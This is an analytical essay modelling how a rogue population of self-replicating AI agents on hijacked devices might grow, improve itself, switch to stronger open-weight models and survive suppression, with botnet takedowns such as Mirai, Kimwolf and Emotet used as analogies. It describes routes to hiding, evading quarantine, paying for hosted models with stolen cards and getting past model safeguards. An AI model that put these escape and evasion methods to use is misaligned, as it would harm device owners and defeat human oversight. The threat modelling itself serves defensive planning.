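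Agents are most useful when research consists of improving one number through many quick experiments. An agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model in two days. It kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran similar experiments on a single server with eight GPUs, and the best changes refined how training adjusts the model's weights.

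A rogue population could run experiments on that scale, but it would gain little from faster training from scratch and more from running faster. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* also mentions an AI system that made one GPU program more than 15% faster than the best human version. If a population made its whole model run 15% faster, and text generation was the only limit on how fast it spread, its doubling time would fall by 13%. The 23-day safe interval in the earlier example would shrink to about 20 days. A defender could plan for a one-time gain of that size.

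### Working without a laboratory

People check the work of OpenAI's agents, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Suppose a project has five steps of four to eight hours each, and an agent gets each step right 35% of the time. If nobody checks the steps, it gets all five right about once in 190 attempts. If it can recognise each failure and retry that step, it finishes the project after about 14 single-step attempts on average. Being able to judge its own work would therefore help a rogue population more than a modest rise in its success rate, but the agents in Epoch's tests and in Kirgis and colleagues' tests judged their own work badly.

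The population would also have less data than a laboratory. It could download public datasets and record its own break-ins, but it would lack a laboratory's private collections and tested training software. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by the team behind the two-paper study, adds that a shortage of computing power or of data from real-world experiments could hold back even agents with better judgement.

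The rogue population's computing budget would be tiny by a laboratory's standards. Two million hijacked devices would give it roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, which cost about $2,400 to $3,800 a day to rent at the prices Palisade gave. OpenAI's median researcher used about as much in AI agents in October, $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used over $23,000 a day. Training takes far larger sums.

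### How far short it would fall of a frontier training run

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. Real training jobs keep it busy for only part of the time, and 35% is a reasonable allowance. Over 30 days, 40 of them would perform

40 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10^22 operations

This is a generous upper bound for scattered household devices. Training requires machines to exchange large updates repeatedly, and home connections would leave most of them idle while they waited for data. Many would also drop out when their owners unplugged them.

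The leading developers do not publish how much computation they use to train their newest models. Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs since then have probably taken more. At 3.6 × 10^22 operations a month, matching Grok 4 would take over 1,100 years. Capturing 1,000 real H100s and keeping them for the whole run would cut that to about 46 years.

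Training over the internet is possible on a smaller scale. One of the largest such runs, completed in March 2026, produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The 40 H100s would need 13 months to do the same work, which is still about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Covenant-72B participants also used data-centre GPUs, wanted the run to succeed, and didn't have anyone seizing their machines.

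Smaller projects would be feasible if the hardware were in one place. OpenRSI, which is building tests of AI research from real development projects, lists a reinforcement-learning task for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes 20,864 H100-hours per run. Forty H100s would finish one run in about 22 days. In 30 days, they could instead do 2,880 jobs of the size PostTrainBench allows. A population with this much hardware could collect many narrow skills or make one serious attempt at improving a large model.

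### Could software progress feed on itself?

The gap in computing power would matter less if a population could keep finding ways to do more with the same machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how this could happen in AI development generally. It assumes a future AI that can do every task in AI research. Better software lets the same hardware run more copies of that AI, or better ones, which then find further improvements. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

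Which effect wins depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To double efficiency again, researchers have to put in 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling took. But there are now twice as many of them, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Days for the first five doublings |
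|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which must happen as software nears its physical limits. If r is below 1, progress slows, but at 0.7 software would still become about 30 times more efficient in the first year.

Forethought draws its evidence from the history of several fields. Estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition (with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. After allowing for kinds of progress that these estimates don't cover, Forethought estimates r at about 1 to 4 for AI software.

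The main objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments. In all these fields, hardware was improving while the software did, and without better hardware the same researchers might have discovered much less. Forethought accepts part of this and lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate at all. But it also argues that experiments use less computing power as software becomes more efficient, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Work on prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning also needs few large experiments.

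OpenAI's own reporting gives the objection some support. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI named computing power as a possible constraint that could become more important as others ease. Training time is another obstacle. If each new generation of models takes months to train, producing ideas faster helps less, though developers could choose shorter runs.

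Even if Forethought is right about laboratories, a rogue population on household devices would be poorly placed to start this process. Its AI could not yet do every research task. Forethought also assumes a frontier developer's hardware, which could run hundreds of thousands of copies that each produce about ten words a second. The 133,000 copies of Gemma on hijacked devices would each produce about a third of a word a second. Their combined output would be at most a fiftieth as large, and it would come from a much weaker model. Forethought holds hardware constant, but each round of suppression would remove some of the rogue population's hardware, leaving it with fewer copies doing research and fewer experiments running at once.

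### Hiding while training

A population could try to make up the difference by gathering more hardware, but that would make it easier to find. Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these aims conflict. Large training runs make it visible, and gathering money and machines attracts attention and takes effort away from self-improvement. The AI could alternate between these tasks, but it would then progress more slowly than an AI with open access to computing power. Turchin thinks this delay matters because a rogue AI is competing with every other AI project.

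One reader objected that secret training is easy, since several small AI companies have trained models without revealing any details. Turchin answered that their data centres presumably know who the customers are. That is a fair reply for large training runs, which need a supplier or a very conspicuous theft, but a weak one for a $30 job on one rented GPU, which would look like thousands of others.

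A round of suppression therefore disrupts long training jobs more than short ones. On the 14-day schedule in the earlier examples, at least one round would fall during the 22-day job on the large Qwen model. The population could save its progress, but if it lost 90% of its hardware, the rest of the job would run at a tenth of the speed until it found replacements. A ten-hour job would fit easily between rounds. A population might also hesitate to retrain itself in case the new model did not keep its aims, but this is less of a concern with a small correction for one skill than with a new model.

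## How much could it gain by switching to, or enlisting, a stronger model?

A rogue population does not have to do any research to get a better model, because AI companies do that work anyway and some publish the weights. Forty H100s would need over 1,100 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, in three and a half hours. Those weights come to about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

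A rogue AI can gain much more by switching to or enlisting a stronger model than its copies gain from inherited notes. Palisade measured a rise in success rate from 6% to 81% in Anthropic's models over nine months. At one attempt an hour, that rise would cut the doubling time from about 12 hours to 70 minutes and shorten the longest safe interval by the same factor of ten. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, inherited notes cut the doubling time by less than half.

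A population that switched to a stronger model would keep much of what it had learned, since the new model could read the old notes and probably use the old tools. It would lose its fine-tuning, because a LoRA adapter works only with the weights it was trained on. The population could train the new model on the same examples, though a better model might not need them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

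A population that relies on published weights will trail the closed frontier by some lag, meaning how many months earlier the frontier had reached the level that a given model has now. Several groups measured the lag in 2026, each in its own way:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of hacking skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the result on 23 October.
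- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set models 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data on the length of task that models can complete.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked for the first day on which a public closed model had scored as high as each open one.
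- *How far behind are open models* pooled about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
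| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The date matters because the lag is shortest when a new open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

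The gain from a stronger model also depends on the skill needed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 had come close to the frontier on general tests, but it scored 32.2% on this one, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. An American official has alleged that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Claude. That could be one reason for the gap, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and such answers would contain little about hacking. Mozilla describes the allegation as "asserted, and unshown".

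Open models don't always trail further on cyber skills, however. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall capability, but one from only four months earlier on cyber. AISI also found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks, but a lag of nearly seven months on a 32-step attack through a simulated corporate network. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to what a rogue population would have to do.

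Developers can also train their models to do well on specific tests. This would explain why open models look much better on benchmarks with public questions, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that open developers do this more. But testers who keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups may make the models perform slightly worse. The gap of eight to ten months could therefore be somewhat too large.

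These figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, but a defender wants to know when an open model will match today's best closed one. The two lags could differ greatly after a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, and AISI warns that its own figure does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. For a population that survives by breaking into computers, six or seven months is a more sensible estimate of the lag than three, and it could be longer.

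### What one interval could add

The lag measures how far behind a population would be, but the strategy depends on how much the population could gain between rounds of suppression. METR scores a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At that rate, the length for open models grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.9) over T months.

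| Interval | Growth at the open models' rate | Growth at the closed models' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | about 600 | about 93 |

The 600-fold figure is probably too high. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and at these rates open models would catch up in about 11 months. For the figure to hold, they would then have to keep pulling ahead of the companies with the most money and computing power. They would more likely slow to the closed models' pace.

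Even at the slower rate, models would improve a lot between rounds if the defender waited years. Mozilla estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can manage tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model behind it by a factor of 1.74 would manage tasks of about seven hours. After three years at the closed rate, that would grow to about 650 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. At the open rate, it would grow to about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. By comparison, Hamas took more than 12 years to increase the range of its rockets about sixfold.

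Models improve in steps, so a population could gain far more in one 14-day interval than the average, which looks negligible. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack. Kimi K3, which followed that summer, completed 17. A population that switched from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 would have made the whole gain at once, making that interval much more dangerous than the ones before. Defenders would know when new weights came out, which is more warning than Israel had of Hamas's tunnels, but they might not know how many copies had adopted the new weights.

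Task length also leaves out much of what a defender needs to know. The tasks a model can complete reliably are much shorter than those it completes half the time. A comment on *How far behind are open models* gives METR's figures for an earlier Kimi model, K2, as 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

The kind of task also makes a large difference. The safety research firm Lyptus measured offensive hacking in the same way and found that Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about three hours, not 12, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, so a higher limit might give a longer time. The length of hacking tasks that models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or increased 4.3-fold a year.

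Task length also does not measure how well a model hides, how fast it runs on poor hardware, or how it copes with an opponent. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. A 600-fold increase in task length would not make a population 600 times as harmful. The increase could have little effect on the doubling time and the survival fraction if the model could already replicate reliably, or a very large effect if it took the model from failing at replication to succeeding.

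### The hardware a stronger model needs

A population can download any open model but may not be able to run it. It would take 20 H100s just to hold Kimi K3's weights in memory. Mozilla lists at least 64 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) for running the model, though eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300s are enough for light use. Smaller setups can only run weaker models. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, about 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single GPU scored 40, about 23 points below.

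The best open model of any size was only three points behind the best closed model. Weak hardware would therefore handicap a population confined to single GPUs much more than the lag in open models would. It would handicap a population running on household devices even more.

Switching to a larger model also means running fewer copies. Forty H100s can run 20 copies of Qwen3.5-122B but, in practice, only one of Kimi K3. Switching between them would therefore lose as many copies as a round of suppression that removed 95% of them. One copy of a large model can serve many agents at once, so the number of agents would fall by less. But defenders could then stop all the agents by shutting down a single site.

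A population might try having one strong copy direct many weak ones, but in Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models made poor use of a larger model's help. Criminals and legitimate businesses would also want the same servers. If the population had to pay for servers, it would be competing with companies that run models at least as good as its own, and if it stole them, it would have to keep replacing the ones their owners took back.

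Newer models of the same size or smaller avoid this trade-off. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B replicated more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times as large. A population that switched from the old model to the new one would spread better and free some of its hardware. A population on scattered, modest machines could use this kind of upgrade, which would depend on how quickly small models improve, not on the headline lag.

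### Using a model that it does not hold

A population without the hardware to run a stronger model could pay to use one hosted by someone else. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens, the limit for one attempt at its simulated corporate attack, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A population with stolen card details could afford many attempts. If one hosting company banned it from using an open model, it could try another company that offered the same one.

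Closed models offer the newest capabilities, but the population would keep access only as long as the provider allowed it. A provider can monitor what customers ask, refuse dangerous requests, close accounts or withdraw a model. In June 2026, a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so service stopped for everyone, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese account of Mozilla's report. A provider would be reluctant to cut off all its paying customers because of one suspicious account, but it could do so quickly if it had to.

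The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but nobody can recall published weights. A round of suppression could therefore take away a rogue population's access to a closed model, but not to an open model it had already copied.

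The population could keep some of that gain after losing access. Before its account was cut off, it might ask a closed model to find security flaws, write better tools or produce examples for fine-tuning. Even a short period of access to a frontier model could therefore help much more than its length suggests, provided that the population got past the safeguards.

Enlisting an independent AI would be less dependable than either. It might refuse, demand something in return, or report the request to its developer. GPT-5.4 often refused to replicate in Palisade's tests, though Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI with attacks without objecting. A population could also hide its purpose and ask for help with one harmless-looking step at a time. Even a willing ally could later leave or change sides, so the population would have less secure access to its capability than if it held the model's weights.

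### Would a successor keep the same aims?

An AI might have a reason to refuse a stronger successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that AIs capable of improving themselves would often choose not to, because the improved system might have different aims and be powerful enough to pursue them at the original's expense. People worry about advanced AI for the same reason.

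His example is an AI that was trained to make paper clips but has come to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The successor finds that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the original reward, but the first AI would regard it as a rival for metal. Using the same reward is not enough to reproduce the first AI's aims, because aims form during training and nobody yet knows how to read them reliably from the weights.

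Whether this fear would stop an AI depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the danger, and making sure that a successor shares its aims. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest and securing the successor's aims the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could secure its successor's aims. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability if the decision were left to AIs.

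Salib assumes that self-improvement takes advanced machine-learning research, so any AI capable of it would also be able to see the danger. This is less convincing when an AI can improve by downloading a stronger model, which takes only enough skill to fetch a file and start it. Models in the replication tests already installed other models when the researchers told them to. An AI could therefore be able to replace itself well before it understood the danger of doing so.

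If an AI understood the risk, it should consider a downloaded model riskier than one it had trained itself, because strangers chose how the downloaded model was trained. It might limit itself to improving its notes, tools and hardware, and Salib regards hardware improvements as less risky. A defender would then face only the slower kinds of improvement.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This is true, but it doesn't answer Salib's point that the smarter system may not have the same goal. A better reply is that an AI under threat might accept that risk. If defenders are likely to delete it next week, it could prefer a successor that shares most of its aims to no successor.

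Another reply is that a few copies careless enough to upgrade could change the whole population, even if most copies did not want to. Suppose that 990 copies refuse to upgrade and double every seven days, while ten upgrade and double every five. If each round of suppression removes the same share of both groups, the upgraded copies will outnumber the others after about 116 days. If the upgraded copies also hide better, so that 20% of them survive each fortnightly round instead of 10%, they will be in the majority after the fourth round, or eight weeks.

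Salib expects AIs could prevent this by cooperating, and he cites game theory research suggesting that they may find cooperation easier than people do. Identical copies might well agree on a policy. But they would have to enforce it on copies whose weights or notes had changed, while scattered across machines and trying not to attract attention. They would also have no control over people who independently started a newer model.

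Much of a present-day agent's purpose comes from the instructions in its scaffolding. A new model given the same instructions might continue the same task, so preserving that purpose through a switch could be easier than Salib's example implies. The new model could still interpret the instructions differently or refuse them. Copies whose new model refused would stop spreading, and the population would come to consist of copies whose new model complied. A defender has little reason to care whether the successors have exactly the same values as their predecessors, so long as they continue to spread and hide.

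### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The Rogue Replication Timeline (Ånestrand, May 2025), an alternative branch of the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a stronger model displacing an existing rogue population. In it, a model that can replicate appears in early 2026, and a capable open model follows about six months later. People release copies deliberately or carelessly, many with money and instructions to earn more. About 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026.

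By December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining population, so the forecast number looks far too high unless the copies were hiding extremely well. The scenario was much closer on the timing of the underlying capability. Claude Opus 4.6, which usually replicated in Palisade's simplified tests, came out in February, and open models had completed the same cycle by May. The six-month delay is also within AISI's range. The scenario seems to have overestimated how quickly a model that could replicate in a test would establish itself against real defences, or how many people would help it.

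In early 2027, Agent-2, a fictional frontier model, replaces most of the older rogue AIs after its weights leak. China steals the model, and the United States uses its own copies for cyberattacks. Some of those copies rent servers, and a cloud provider notices the unusual purchases. Someone there extracts the weights and sells access instead of reporting the purchases. Within a month of the model's deployment for cyberwarfare, anyone with enough hardware can run it. The number of rogue AIs reaches about a million by April.

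Nobody has publicly reported a leak of this kind, and the events of early 2027 are still to come. The hardware is the least plausible part of the scenario. Ånestrand describes Agent-2 as very large, and if it needed as much memory as Kimi K3 and each installation served 100 agents, a million agents would require 10,000 installations and 200,000 H100s. A population could hardly rent or steal that many without attracting attention, so a leaked frontier model would probably spread first among a much smaller number of well-equipped users.

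The leak itself would still be serious because it would reduce the lag to almost nothing in one step. Anyone who obtained the weights could start a new population of rogue AIs that did not descend from the old ones. Removing 90% of the older copies in January would do very little to slow stronger ones that arrived in March.

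## How fast can defenders strike, and do they improve too?

Nobody has yet had to suppress a rogue AI population. The closest measured case is the criminal botnet, which police, internet providers and security firms have fought for more than twenty years. Their best clean-ups removed most of the infections they reached, but they reached few infections overall, and some botnets came back with designs that the same attack could no longer stop. Defenders also have their own AI, usually months ahead of anything a rogue population could download. So far it has helped them find software flaws much faster than they can fix them.

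### Cleaning up after Mirai

La Nouvelle Tribune's (2026) account of Zhou and Freeman's replication study mentions one figure in the defenders' favour. It concerns Mirai, malware that spreads among routers, cameras, video recorders and storage drives, often by trying factory passwords. When an internet provider quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% were clean within 14 days, compared with 74% of those who received no notice.

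The figure comes from Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned infected customers of a European provider with several million customers to three groups. The provider blocked the first group from all but 41 approved websites and showed them a page of instructions. It emailed the same advice to the second group, and did not contact the third for 14 days.

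| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

A customer counted as clean only if they did not appear in the researchers' infection data for a further 21 days. The data came from a daily list of infected addresses, a set of decoy devices, and about 300,000 unused internet addresses that Mirai probes when scanning for devices to infect.

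Email made no measurable difference to cleanup, but quarantine did. Only three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected after 14 days, though the groups were so small that two more failures would have lowered the cleanup rate to 88%.

Customers whom the provider did not notify recovered at a high rate partly because Mirai usually stays in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. Business customers, who probably leave their equipment on, recovered less often. The provider did not notify them either, and only 58% were clean after 14 days.

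Restarting a device does not fix the vulnerability that let Mirai in, so the device can quickly be reinfected. In the laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices were reinfected within an hour of a restart, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes. But among 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only 5% showed another infection in the following five months. About 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, which would account for some of the difference. It would not explain why most customers who were not notified also stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation, so defenders should hesitate to rely on the low reinfection rate.

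Malware that saves itself to disk is much harder to remove than malware that stays only in memory, such as Mirai. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink et al., 2022) followed 760 customers of a Dutch provider, 228 of whom had QSnatch, which infects network storage drives and blocks their updates. The manufacturer's removal instructions had 84 steps. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch infections remained, and the average QSnatch infection lasted five times as long as the average Mirai infection. A rogue AI would probably resemble QSnatch more than Mirai, because a copy that kept its weights only in memory would have to download several gigabytes again after every restart.

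### What the clean-up was worth

To estimate the survival fraction s, the defender has to compare quarantine with doing nothing, because the doubling time describes a population left alone and so already accounts for machines lost when their owners switch them off. Quarantine left 8% infected where inaction left 26%, so the round itself cut the number of infections to about 31% of what it would have been. Setting s to 0.08 because 92% of infections disappeared would count the switched-off machines twice. With a doubling time of seven days, it would overstate the longest safe interval, putting it at about 26 days.

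| Who takes part in the quarantine | Survival fraction (s) | Doublings undone | Longest safe interval if D = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every infected customer | 0.31 | 1.7 | about 12 days |
| Customers of every consumer broadband provider in the world | 0.39 | 1.3 | about 9 days |
| One infected customer in ten | 0.93 | 0.1 | less than 1 day |

The middle row uses Çetin and colleagues' finding that nearly 88% of Mirai infections were on consumer broadband networks. The last row is closest to what providers have done. The provider in the trial acted only on the daily list of infected addresses, which on a typical day showed about a tenth of the infections detected through the unused addresses. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers, although they claimed to notify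 all they knew of.

Providers have little reason to do more because they pay for the clean-up while most of the benefit goes to others. About half of the quarantined customers in the trial phoned the help desk, and some could not work. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* mentions a medium-sized provider that spent 1–2% of its revenue on security-related support calls.

The speed of a clean-up matters as much as its coverage. The QSnatch clean-up took 180 days to cut infections to 30% of their starting number, which reversed about 1.7 doublings. A population that doubled every seven days would recover from that loss in 12 days. QSnatch spread far more slowly, so the delay did less harm than it would against a fast-growing AI.

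### Takedowns and returns

Police usually attack the servers that control a botnet instead of cleaning each infected device. Seizing those servers can disable millions of machines at once, though the malware stays on them until someone removes it.

Kimwolf, the botnet whose size Zhou and Freeman used in their estimates, shows how quickly operators can respond. By December 2025 it had infected about 1.8 million devices, mainly cheap Android TV boxes. That month, unknown parties took over its control domains, the web addresses from which infected devices got their instructions. The Chinese research group XLab counted at least three such takedowns, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counts two in *Kimwolf v7*.

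Kimwolf's operators had a new control server running by 18 December, and 21 more by the end of January. They also changed how infected devices find those servers. Investigators can seize a normal web domain through the company that registered it. According to CyberScoop, the operators moved the servers' address to the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on thousands of computers that no registrar controls. Version 7, which Unit 42 discovered on 3 February, also had a backup address on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Unit 42 describes the backup as a direct response to the December takedowns.

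On 19 March, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected over three million devices. Nearly two dozen companies helped, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). The operation came about three months after XLab first documented Kimwolf, which is quick by police standards. But Kimwolf's version 7 had already been running since February, according to Bada's *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (2026). The police had hit a design the operators were already leaving behind. An arrest followed in May, which may have hurt Kimwolf more than the loss of its servers.

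Emotet, a botnet that spread by email, took longer to bring down and longer to return. German police opened their investigation in August 2018, and in January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers. American investigators had counted over 1.6 million infected computers in the preceding months. In April 2021, police used the botnet's own update system to delete Emotet from infected computers. Measured by the number of infected machines, s was close to zero, and the formula would have predicted a very long peace. Yet Emotet reappeared with new encryption in November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, less than a tenth of the earlier total.

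Emotet returned with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, whose infected computers began installing the new version. TrickBot had survived a takedown in October 2020, when Microsoft obtained a court order against it and disabled 120 of the 128 control servers it had identified. Measured by servers, s was about 0.06. But the infected computers stayed infected, and in February 2021, with Emotet gone, the security firm Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most common malware in the world. Similarly, if a defender completely suppresses one rogue population, another population or a person with a saved copy may be able to start it again.

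These botnets had servers that defenders could seize. Anthropic expects an AI replicator to be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off" (The Korea Times). Sality, a botnet active since 2003, had no central point either, because its infected machines passed instructions to one another. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits this design with keeping it alive until September 2026, when law enforcement and the security firm CrowdStrike stopped it by redirecting thousands of its machines to servers they controlled. Sality had just over 15,000 machines by then, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. Its long life shows that a botnet without a centre can last, but is weaker evidence on whether a large one could resist a determined effort to stop it.

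The time between rounds is the more serious problem. At a doubling time of seven days, a population grows about 7,400-fold in three months, roughly the time it took to organise the Kimwolf seizure. Each round would then have to remove 99.99% of the copies to keep the population from growing. But later rounds can be much faster once the defenders have legal authority and know the network. Within about a week of announcing its court order against TrickBot, Microsoft had disabled 120 servers, including 58 of the 59 that TrickBot's operators had set up as replacements.

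### An adversary that can reason about its removal

Botnets already have intelligent operators who study each takedown and change the design. Judging by the Kimwolf botnet, this can take a few weeks. An AI on an infected device could respond to some attacks without waiting for an operator to write a new version, though a small model on slow hardware might need days.

The survival fractions from server seizures would apply least to rogue AI. An ordinary bot that loses its control server does nothing until it finds another, but a copy of a rogue AI has its own model and could keep working alone if that model runs on machines the defenders have not reached. Seizures would work better against a population whose copies depended on a few large servers or on an account with an AI company. Arrests would help only if a person still controlled the AI.

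Cleaning and securing the devices would carry over better, because software can't run on a machine that someone has wiped and properly secured, however well it reasons. But the 92% figure comes from malware that did nothing to avoid quarantine. Çetin and colleagues could tell which devices were infected because Mirai constantly probes the internet for new devices to infect. They would have counted a device as clean if its copy of Mirai had stopped probing for five weeks.

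Customers could release themselves from quarantine by filling in a web form saying how they had fixed the problem, which restored the connection at once. An AI agent on the home network could fill in the form as easily as the customer could. The provider withdrew self-release from customers who went back into quarantine twice within 30 days.

Hiding in these ways would slow the population's spread, but it could still make a round of suppression look more successful than it was. The defender would then schedule the next round too late.

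### How one round makes the next one harder

Suppression can select for copies that the defender's method misses, even if the adversary has no intelligence. Restarting a device removes Mirai but not QSnatch, so if providers ask everyone to restart their devices, the same request will achieve less next time. Selection can also favor one botnet over another. Kimwolf and its rivals compete for the same vulnerable devices, according to Krebs on Security, so removing one botnet without securing the devices leaves more of them for the others.

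A round of suppression also shows the adversary what the defender can do. Kimwolf's operators learned from the takeover of their domains which part of the design was weak, and they replaced it. Version 7 also no longer contains the code that breaks into new devices, which suggests to Unit 42 that separate programs now do that job. A defender who captures a copy of version 7 therefore learns less about how it spreads.

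Other groups can learn from the same round. On 2 January the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was using to reach devices inside home networks. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but the operators of several other botnets then copied the method. Publishing was probably still right, because people can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Rogue AI copies could read the same reports, along with court filings and press releases about each operation.

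A controlled trial in Ethiopia's trachoma campaign measured how strongly antibiotic treatment selects for resistance. *Antibiotic Selection Pressure and Macrolide Resistance in Nasopharyngeal Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Skalet, Cevallos and colleagues, 2010) compared 12 communities whose children received azithromycin every three months with 12 that received none until the trial ended. It tested for resistance in pneumococcus, a common bacterium in children's noses and throats that the programme was not trying to treat. Over a year, four rounds of treatment raised the share of children carrying resistant pneumococcus from 3.6% to 46.9%, making the drug much less useful against that bacterium. In the untreated communities, the share was 9.2% at the end.

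That share doubled about every three months, which makes the earlier example of a survival fraction that doubles every six months look less extreme. But the two quantities are different, because a resistant bacterium can survive the drug almost every time, while an AI copy that hides well may still be found by other means.

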